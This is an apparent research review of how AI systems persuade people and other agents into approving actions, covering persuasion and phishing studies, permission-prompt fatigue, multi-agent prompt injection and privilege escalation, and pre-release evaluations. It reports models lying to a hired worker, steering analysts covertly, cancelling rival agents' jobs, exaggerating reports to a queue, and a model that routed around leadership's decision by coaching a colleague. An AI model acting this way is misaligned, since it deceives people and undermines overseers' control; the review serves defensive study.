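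The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. The Anaconda maintainer may also have had trouble noticing false claims, although a political chat is only a rough model for code review.

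Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is reassuring about elections, where an opinion has to last until polling day, but less so about deputies, because an approval takes effect at once. For example, a maintainer who regrets an approval a month later may already have shipped the code.

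### Signatures, donations and clicks

Some of the same researchers also tested whether AI can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In the treatment group, an AI spent about seven minutes urging each person to sign one of eight real petitions. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

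Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They were also more likely to give money to the organization.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. We therefore can't use the much larger body of research on beliefs to estimate how many people will do what an AI asks. If the same pattern holds at work, an agent would have most success with colleagues already inclined to say yes.

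Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured actions in their fourth experiment. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked by text with an AI, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

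These actions required little of the participants, who mostly understood them. A person who gives a few pence to a real charity after hearing good reasons is not a confused deputy. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

A smaller experiment did involve deception. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

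With 22 people, those percentages mean about ten installations versus four. The partners also recommended different apps with different explanations, so the AI's request may simply have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers would probably have done better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can win enough trust to get a favor than that it does so better than people. These volunteers fit the test for a confused deputy better than the petition signers do, because they were wrong about who was asking and why.

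Phishing trials test similar deception with a single message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent each person one of four kinds of email and counted how many people clicked the link.

| Who wrote the email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
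| AI with some human help | 56% |

The AI only matched the experts, but an AI can write many such messages at little cost. The result dates from December 2024, so it is weak evidence of the limits of current models. A click is also only the start of most attacks. Someone who follows a link may still refuse to enter a password, and we can't tell from the click rates how many people would have entered one.

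In a newer study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails that people had reported. Both groups had moderate knowledge of phishing. The comparison probably favors the AI, since somebody had already recognized the reported emails as phishing. Ratings also don't measure what people would do with the same email in a busy inbox, so the 2024 trial is still the better evidence about actions.

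A deputy can also help by giving away information. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) describes AISI experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception. The AI systems were better than humans at getting players to reveal a secret, even though players had an incentive to keep it if their partner was an AI. A secret in a game matters much less than a work password, but these players did have a reason to be on guard.

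### Steering people who think they are deciding

An AI adviser can influence what a person approves by shaping their judgment, without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) was an early test of this. People made fictional business decisions using more information than they could absorb without an AI's help. Anthropic told some versions of its model to steer participants toward the wrong decision without seeming suspicious.

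Only the most aggressive version had a statistically significant effect, and it also made people more suspicious. Many noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others accepted bad advice without question, which Anthropic thought might reflect apathy or too much trust rather than skillful manipulation. The experiment was small and used models that are now obsolete, so it is mainly useful as a starting point.

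Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found larger effects. They had 233 people rate four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, then consult one of three AIs and rate the options again. One AI was neutral, one secretly aimed to promote a worse option, and one had the same hidden aim plus a set of established influence tactics.

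In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, two AI advisers with hidden aims raised people's odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of the people who used these advisers still called them helpful. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

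In an October 2026 experiment for Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand a paid advisory program, end it, or try it for another year.

The analysts had to make four choices between defensible options, such as whether to weight all farms equally or give large farms more weight. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cooperative would expand the program if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points. Whoever made those choices therefore largely determined the recommendation.

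For each choice, and for the final recommendation, Anthropic tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favor and did not tell the analysts. The analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had no influence. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that when an analyst had already settled on an option and the agent suggested the other, the analyst switched in 60% of cases.

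When Anthropic later asked the analysts to explain their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's reasoning, but only 15% said that the agent had influenced them. A manager reading the report would take the recommendation and reasons to be an expert's own, even though a coin toss and a persuasive agent had produced much of both.

Every option was reasonable, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. An analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a suggestion, and might resist one that was plainly wrong. The analysts also knew statistics but not farming, and Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to sway. The trial therefore doesn't show how many experts would approve something harmful. But a misaligned agent could do a lot of damage through choices that each look defensible, and these analysts offered little resistance to choices of that kind.

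The three experiments also don't measure a trend from 2024 to 2026. Participants in Anthropic's first test could check the model's work against a correct answer, but the analysts in its later trial had no correct answer. That difference could explain much of the gap in suspicion, even if the models had not improved.

### Permission prompts and code review

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky step. A user who approves the step acts as the agent's deputy. The prompt is a useful safeguard only if the user reads it, understands it and is willing to refuse.

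Many permission prompts make it hard for users to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user is essentially guessing. Other products show the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most people can't. Even a programmer may see only the name of a script and not what it will do.

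People stop reading approval prompts when they are frequent and uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the user approved something without enough information to judge it.

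These figures don't measure how often people accept bad requests, because people don't report prompts that went well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company's log wouldn't show which of these reasons applied.

The practitioners also described agents that did more than they were asked to do but stayed within their permissions. Better permission prompts would not have prevented this, because the agents did not need to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites work by Michael and Roesner, who studied 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between constant permission prompts and an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't inspect.

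He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied real code reviews at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

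| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. If both changes cover about the same period, the number with no human review increased about ninefold. Reviewers kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, and handled most of the extra work by approving about twice as many without comment.

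Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss security incidents and slower damage. The result supports reviewers who had decided that most changes needed little attention.

The study is much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and an attacker would try to keep them from noticing, as the XZ Utils attacker did. Silent approval also doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add. The study shows that the company had less human attention available for each change, but it doesn't show how many malicious changes more attention would have caught.

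### What happens when an agent can keep asking

Even a good reviewer has trouble with repeated requests. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of bad requests and judges each one independently, so that earlier requests have no effect on later ones. The chance that the reviewer catches all of $n$ bad requests is 0.95 multiplied by itself $n$ times. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}.$$

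This passes 50% at the 14th request. The table also gives figures for a reviewer who catches 99%, and for two reviewers who each catch 95%, err independently and must both approve.

| Bad requests | One reviewer, 95% | One reviewer, 99% | Two reviewers, 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 12% |
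| 100 | 99% | 63% | 22% |

An agent that works for days could easily make 50 requests, and some deputies can do serious damage with a single approval. But the figures assume that the outcome of one request doesn't affect the others. If that's wrong, they may be too high or too low.

The risk is lower if a reviewer's mistakes are consistent. If a reviewer always recognizes 95% of possible bad requests and never recognizes the other 5%, an agent's chance of getting a bad request approved stays at 5% however often it resubmits that request.

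Risk also falls if a refusal has consequences. If someone shuts the agent down the first time a reviewer catches a bad request, the agent succeeds only if its first bad request passes, so its chance of success stays at 5%. A refusal can also alert other people, as a student's public warning may have alerted the maintainer in AISI's test. What an organization does after a refusal can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in the reviewer's accuracy, since a reviewer who catches 99% of bad requests instead of 95% still has a 39% chance of approving at least one out of 50.

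*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is often helpful, because the agent may find a way to finish the task without accessing sensitive data. But it also means that a user who refuses an ordinary permission prompt usually gets another request rather than an investigation.

Fatigue makes the risk higher than the table shows. If a reviewer's chance of missing a bad request starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each request, the chance that at least one of ten bad requests passes is 63%, compared with 40% if the chance stays at 5%. The one-point rise is invented, and real figures are hard to find. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems on simulated approvers. Flooding one type of simulated approver with requests always succeeded when the system didn't limit requests. With limits, it still succeeded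 in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs.

In the simulation, limits helped even when they didn't solve the problem. A separate model of fatigue depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and the best policy changed when the researchers changed those assumptions. They conclude that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

If two reviewers rely on the same AI to explain a change, a misleading explanation could also fool both, and the second signature would add little. The analysts in Anthropic's trial took most of their choices from an agent while believing they had reasoned for themselves, so two such experts could agree without either judging independently.

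### From paid participants to trained staff

Most of these experiments used paid participants talking to a stranger about something with low stakes. An employee who controls a payment system has more to lose from a mistake. The employee may have had security training, can call a colleague, and often has to follow a set procedure, whatever the argument for skipping it. The AI also needs a way to contact anyone it is trying to persuade.

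Paid participants also give an AI an unusual amount of attention. In the political conversations, people spent a median of 14 minutes with it, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a survey. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. He sees no evidence of this. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's advantage in the lab carries over to the real world, but thinks it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are.

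These are good reasons to doubt claims about mass persuasion, but they apply less well to an agent seeking approval. Changing an election means reaching thousands of people who are free to ignore the message, while an agent may need only one maintainer or manager to say yes. One successful request would not show up in any measure of public opinion.

The effects could be larger at work than in experiments. An office agent doesn't need to win its colleagues' attention, because answering its requests is part of their job. If most of its requests are sensible, approving them quickly will usually turn out well, which will strengthen the habit. The agent may also know more about the task than the person reviewing it. And a company that measures its engineers by how much they ship, like the one He and colleagues studied, gives them a reason to review quickly.

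The two studies of professionals partly bridge the gap. Anthropic's analysts had relevant skills, but the agent never asked them to approve anything harmful. He and colleagues observed employees doing their real jobs but could not tell how many of the changes were malicious. A more direct test would place harmless imitations of bad requests in an organization's ordinary work, with management's consent, and count how many the staff approved. Companies already test staff this way with simulated phishing emails, and they could do the same with requests from agents.

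## Experiments in which one agent gets a more privileged agent to act

Researchers can send AI agents fake requests thousands of times, whereas a company has to be careful when it tests its employees this way. They build a small system of agents, give one a permission that another lacks, and count how often the agent with the permission uses it when it shouldn't. In most of these experiments, an outsider has tampered with the agent that makes the request. Only a few examine what agents do without an attacker, which is the more relevant case for a misaligned model.

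### How agents divide the work

Developers who combine several agents usually give each a narrow job. One might read web pages and emails, another plan the work, and a third change files or spend money. This is partly a safety measure, because the only agent that reads strangers' text directly is one that can do little damage. But the third agent relies on what the others tell it, so they can still pass on a bad instruction.

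*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual multi-agent system as a hierarchy in which agents carry out instructions from above without independently checking them. According to *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), agents complete more tasks when they trust each other more, but they also reveal more than they should and drift further from what anyone authorized. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested 1,488 chains in which one agent sought help from another that held sensitive information, and likewise found that risk rose with trust.

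In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 models would carry out a harmful command that reached them by different routes. Seventeen did so when the command was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on after reading text planted by an outside attacker. Most of the models also obeyed without another agent's involvement, so the difference comes from the few that refused the command by another route but carried it out when an agent passed it on.

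### A search agent and a smart lock

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one agent acting as another's deputy. A user's system has an agent that controls the locks at home. The user installs a third-party web browser application that comes with a search agent. The search agent has no access to the locks, but its author has secretly instructed it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The system broadcasts the request to every agent, and the lock agent opens the door.

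The adversary here is a planted agent. Ji and colleagues also opened the door using an honest search agent that had read text from an outside attacker. They reproduced the attack on two other platforms, one of which sends messages to individual agents instead of broadcasting them. They present the lock as a case study without counting trials, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

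Their defense, SEAgent, labels agents and tools by how trustworthy they are and how much harm they could do, then tracks the path of each request. One of its rules blocks any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many agents lie between them. This rule stopped the door from opening. A service that checked only the last caller would have allowed the action, because that caller was the trusted lock agent.

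In a larger test on a standard benchmark of planted instructions, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero. That benchmark doesn't involve one agent asking another to act, so the evidence for the rule about unverified agents still comes from the case study.

The rule works only if someone has labeled the requester as unverified. Ji and colleagues assume that agents never exceed their privileges unless an outsider prompts them to. A misaligned search agent supplied by the system's own developer would probably have been labeled trusted, and the rule would have let its request through. The researchers' definition of privilege escalation covers such an agent, because it includes any action beyond the minimum the user's request requires. But they acknowledge that a defender often doesn't know that minimum in advance.

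### Requests described as already approved

The lock agent obeyed a bare request, whereas *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a request comes with a claim of approval. An outside adversary wrote a task, a planner turned it into steps, and an executor with no real tools responded to them in text. The researchers ran 30 harmful scenarios three times each on four small executor models, and an AI judge decided whether each executor had complied.

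The researchers delivered the planner's steps either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had already approved them. The statement raised compliance by 16 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Other AI judges also scored many of the answers differently. A claim of approval may sway some models, but this experiment doesn't show that models generally defer to it.

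Presenting a harmful task as routine work had a clearer effect. When the attacker did this, compliance over 114 scenarios rose by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for Claude. The planner also did little to block harmful tasks unless it refused outright. In one set of runs, the GPT executor complied 6% of the time when the planner refused and 79% when the planner produced steps. Some of that gap may arise because the planner refused the most obviously harmful tasks, which the executor would have been less likely to carry out anyway.

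Liu and colleagues then told the executors to evaluate each task independently. Compliance fell from 60% to 13% for GPT and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. Just removing the claim of approval helped DeepSeek but not GPT, so most of the benefit seems to have come from telling the executors to judge for themselves.

### How an unverified claim becomes an approval

An action can also appear authorized without anyone faking an approval. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies systems in which an agent says that an action is authorized but that nobody has verified this. Other agents then summarize the message or shorten it for storage, and the warning may be lost before the message reaches a monitor, a model that approves or refuses proposed actions. Hu calls this "verification-status laundering". It is a form of authority laundering that doesn't require any component to be malicious.

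Hu wrote 16 safe actions and 40 risky ones that would be acceptable with real authorization, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Eleven monitors judged the actions with different versions of the claim. The table shows how often five of the monitors approved the actions.

| Monitor | Claim marked unverified | Same claim, no mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
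| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These monitors treated an unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. Even when the warning was present, it had no effect on Mistral-7B and little effect on several other monitors. Most of the monitors were small models, so larger ones might respond more to such warnings.

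Ordinary handoffs often removed the warning. Summarizers left it out of 10% to 13% of their outputs, and the models that shortened messages for storage left it out of 36% to 90%. Hu then ran whole chains that ended with one of three monitors. The monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% after the handoffs. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent took a peer's "GO" for authorization, while the monitors in Hu's chains received a claim that had come to look more official than it was.

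While the warning was present, however, the monitors also refused between 47% and 100% of the safe requests, compared with none after it was gone. The warning made them more cautious about everything but no better at separating legitimate requests from risky ones.

Hu found no reliable fix through wording alone. A better summarizer kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions, perhaps because the summaries often moved the warning away from the claim it qualified. An instruction to reject unverified claims worked for two monitors, made a third more vulnerable and caused Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Liu and colleagues' skeptical instruction may therefore have similar drawbacks in some systems. Hu recommends attaching the claim's status as separate data that no model can rewrite, but did not build such a system.

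### A four-agent pipeline with an independent check

Another approach is to assume that the approving agent will sometimes fail and to check the action itself. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested this on a system with four roles. A Supervisor routed each task, a Researcher read documents, a Validator decided whether to approve, and an Executor could change a database of 1,000 email records. The system was supposed to block 24 of the 60 tasks. The researchers ran the full set three times for each main condition, using a version of Google's Gemma 4 model.

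One attack replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything and held the key for signing approvals. The unprotected Executor carried out every unsafe task. The protected Executor, which required a signed token for the specific task and checked the action against a separate policy, carried out none.

In a smaller test with a single run of the 60 tasks per condition, the policy stopped every unsafe action even without tokens. Tokens alone gave no protection, because the false Validator could sign its own approvals. Tokens should still help against attackers who don't have the key, but this test did not include such attackers.

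In the other attack, an outsider put a false approval in a document that the Researcher read. No unsafe task went through, even without protection, because the real Validator treated the approval as suspicious. But this suspicion also led it to block about half of the legitimate tasks. When an additional agent deleted such claims before they reached the Validator, it blocked only 7% of legitimate tasks. With the claims deleted, it approved 3 of 72 unsafe requests, but the policy check stopped those.

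This Validator was much less easily misled than many of Hu's monitors, perhaps because the false approval was easy to spot, and a subtler one might have worked. The policy check did not use the document as input, so the document's wording could not affect the result.

The perfect results depend on a correct policy. In the main tests, the policy used the same labels that the researchers used for scoring. The researchers also wrote a simple list of permitted actions without using those labels. The list matched the labels on all 60 tasks, but the same team had written the tasks. The experiment shows that an Executor can enforce a correct policy against a corrupt approver, but writing such a policy for a busy company would be much harder.

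*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates bad decisions from bad outcomes in the same way, but with single agents. In about 6,400 decisions across 128 scenarios, text planted by outsiders led five small models to request 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Hagverdiyev submitted each request unchanged under different kinds of credential. Of the 2,054 actions, 1,649 went through with a broad credential and none with credentials limited to the task.

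After each refusal, the model made one more decision, and none of those decisions caused harm. This is mildly reassuring, but one decision is a short test of what models do after a refusal.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes an experiment with no attacker. Two agents running the same model each had to get a software release through a shared build system before a deadline. Each had written instructions to manage its own release, but its account could also cancel the other's jobs. Nobody told either agent to interfere.

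Kanchi varied the reward, whether the software listed interference among the suggested actions, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. The table shows how many of 52 runs included interference.

| Reward depends on | Interference listed | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
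| The agent's own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tools for interfering in every run, but used them only when the software also listed interference as an option. They interfered most often when they were competing and could see what they would gain. A smaller test in another environment showed much the same pattern, although one GLM-5 agent interfered when the option was not listed.

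Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. They mostly explained that interference would be harmful or unfair, and less often that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. They might therefore be less careful about unauthorized actions that seem harmless. Opus 5.5 may also have suspected it was being tested.

Kanchi had deliberately put one agent behind and given it a way to gain by interfering, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The agents also used their own permissions, so they did not need a deputy. Kanchi's second environment did have a deputy, a queue of security incidents that gave a scarce slot to the most severe incident, even if that meant taking it from a less severe one. An agent could tamper with the other agent's incident directly, or exaggerate the severity of its own so that the queue would give it the other's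 slot.

Kanchi then blocked direct tampering, either with a fixed rule or with an AI judge. Without a block, the other agent had missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either block, it missed at most one. But agents still exaggerated five times in 240 runs, and in one of those runs the other agent missed its deadline. The queue fits the definition of a confused deputy, although Kanchi doesn't call it one. It used its authority over the slot because of a false report from an agent that could no longer interfere directly.

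In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a wider range of everyday tasks, 286 in all, based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed this rate.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A defense that detects only malicious instructions would miss many of these cases. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't, though more careful agents may be more likely to ask. Many of the violations were minor, such as reacting to a post without permission, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often agents try to gain authority.

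### Compromised and misaligned requesters

A compromised agent and a misaligned agent may send the same message to a more privileged agent. The compromised agent sends it because an outsider instructed it to, while the misaligned agent can send it without any outside instructions, and different measures would stop each.

| Study | What starts the unauthorized action | What carries it out or approves it |
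|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues | An outside attacker | A second agent |
| Ji and colleagues | A planted agent or an outside attacker | The lock agent |
| Liu and colleagues | An outside attacker | The executor |
| Hu | An unverified claim, with no attacker needed | The monitor |
| Safin and colleagues | A corrupt Validator or an outside attacker | The Executor |
| Hagverdiyev | An outside attacker | The agent itself |
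| Kanchi | The model itself | The agent itself, or the incident queue |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model itself or an outside attacker | The agent itself |

None of these studies tests whether a model, without being told to, will get another AI agent to do something the model isn't allowed to do itself. When models acted on their own, they could either act directly or submit misleading information to a simple queue, and in the studies of agents persuading other agents, the researchers supplied the bad request.

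Results about the deputy carry over fairly well to cases where the requesting agent is misaligned. The lock agent saw only a message, so it would presumably have opened the door if a misaligned search agent had written the same words. Hu's results carry over too, because a monitor can receive an unsupported claim as an approval whatever the original agent's goals. Controls that examine the action don't depend on those goals either. Safin and colleagues' policy check would have blocked an unsafe action whether the Validator was hijacked, misaligned or mistaken.

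We can't infer from a request's success rate how often a misaligned model would make such a request. Defenses aimed at outsiders, such as filters for planted text and rules against unverified agents, would miss the model's requests. A misaligned Validator would hold its signing key legitimately, so the relevant test from Safin and colleagues is the harsher one, in which the attacker had the key.

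These success rates could be lower or higher than a misaligned agent would achieve. They may be too low because most of the attacks used fixed text, while a misaligned agent could draw on its knowledge of the project and try a different explanation after a refusal. But an agent might also write a clumsy request or give up, and researchers chose many of the attacks because they expected them to work, so the rates may instead be too high.

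An outside attacker may compromise only one agent, but a flaw from training would be in every copy of the model, including a copy that reviews requests. In the Hugging Face attack, copies of one model often encouraged each other. A reviewer based on a different model would be less likely to share the flaw, and a fixed rule would not have it because it isn't trained.

Most of these defenses also assume that one organization controls both the requester and the deputy. Reid and colleagues point out that an organization loses this control when its agents deal with agents that others run. A developer can put a policy check in front of its own executor, but a misaligned model with internet access could look for an agent whose owner hasn't added one.

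## How developers and evaluators test models for this before release

Before a model's release, its developer and outside evaluators test how it is likely to behave. A few of these tests bear on whether it would look for a person, service or other agent to act for it.

### The worker who solved CAPTCHAs for GPT-4

In 2023, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to block automated software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI published an excerpt in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The evaluators had arranged much of what happened, and they later gave a fuller account in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*.

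ARC Evals, which later became METR, told the model in its prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and had to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It gave the model a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described the results in text.

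The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to the worker. The worker solved one puzzle, asked if the model was a robot, and solved a second after the model answered falsely. By then the second puzzle had expired, so the model never logged in.

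The evaluators therefore chose who would act for the model both times, but the model came up with the lie, reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The published parts of the prompt contain no instruction to do this, though the false name may have suggested it. The worker was wrong about who was making the request, but had already solved a puzzle before raising the question, and so might have helped even if told the truth.

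ARC Evals gave this much help because it wanted to explore abilities the model did not quite have, and it later stopped helping agents that got stuck. By 2026 the agent that pressed the open-source maintainer needed no such help.

### Whether a model can and whether it will

The GPT-4 test mainly measured capability, meaning what a model can do when someone wants it to. Evaluators in such a test state the goal and remove obstacles to find the most the model can achieve. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. Evaluators give the model an ordinary assignment and an opportunity to misbehave, don't tell it to misbehave, and count how often it does.

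If a model can't do something even when encouraged, its inclinations matter less. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on this argument. When instructed to complete a hidden side task under monitoring, the model succeeded 18% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that it would very probably get caught if it had a hidden goal of its own. Adversarial tests like this measure how often a model can get past oversight. They rarely include real people, partly because evaluators need to repeat them many times and can't freely deceive someone's staff.

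The argument works only if the evaluators got the model to do its best. Anthropic disregarded the result of another test of the same model because it decided that the model had not done its best. Tests of manipulation have a different weakness. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of running influence campaigns, for which the company used a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The score fell in a range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated. The persuasion experiments with real participants are better evidence of what models can do to people, though they don't measure what a model would try unprompted.

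Developers also test resistance to prompt injection, where the model is the deputy. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one outside benchmark for this before release. The same model pressed the maintainer and published a malicious package. A model that is good at refusing strangers' improper requests can still make its own, so developers have to test for both.

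### An agent that coached a colleague

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the propensity test closest to this pattern. The researchers searched for misbehavior in simulated workplaces, using an AI auditor that played the tested model's colleagues and made up the results of the model's actions. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic. The company was about to announce that its new model could withstand 150 examples of a certain attack. Atlas found an older test in which the new model had failed at 15 examples.

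Atlas complained to the head of evaluations, the team lead and then the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this, but after the launch the head of evaluations resigned and the older files disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a channel shared with other AI companies but could not post there.

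Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post. It gave her evidence she would not have found alone, told her that other companies were praising the misleading result, and offered her all its documents if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her several times that she didn't have to do anything. Jenny was frightened and hesitated, but then asked for help wording a question that would look like ordinary scientific curiosity. Atlas drafted the question and she posted it.

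Jenny used a permission that Atlas lacked, but she knew who was asking and why, so she was closer to an accomplice than to a confused deputy. The company and the channel's other readers were misled, because they saw what looked like a routine question from a researcher. Atlas was laundering authority, even though the underlying concern was legitimate. Lynch and colleagues object to what Atlas did after leadership told it to drop the matter, not to the internal complaints. A model with a mistaken or selfish reason could persuade a colleague in the same way.

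The researchers then ran a version of this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. They counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without authorization. That happened in 9 of 260 runs, three of them with Opus 4.7 and one each with six other models. It did not happen in any run with Opus 4.5, the model that had coached Jenny.

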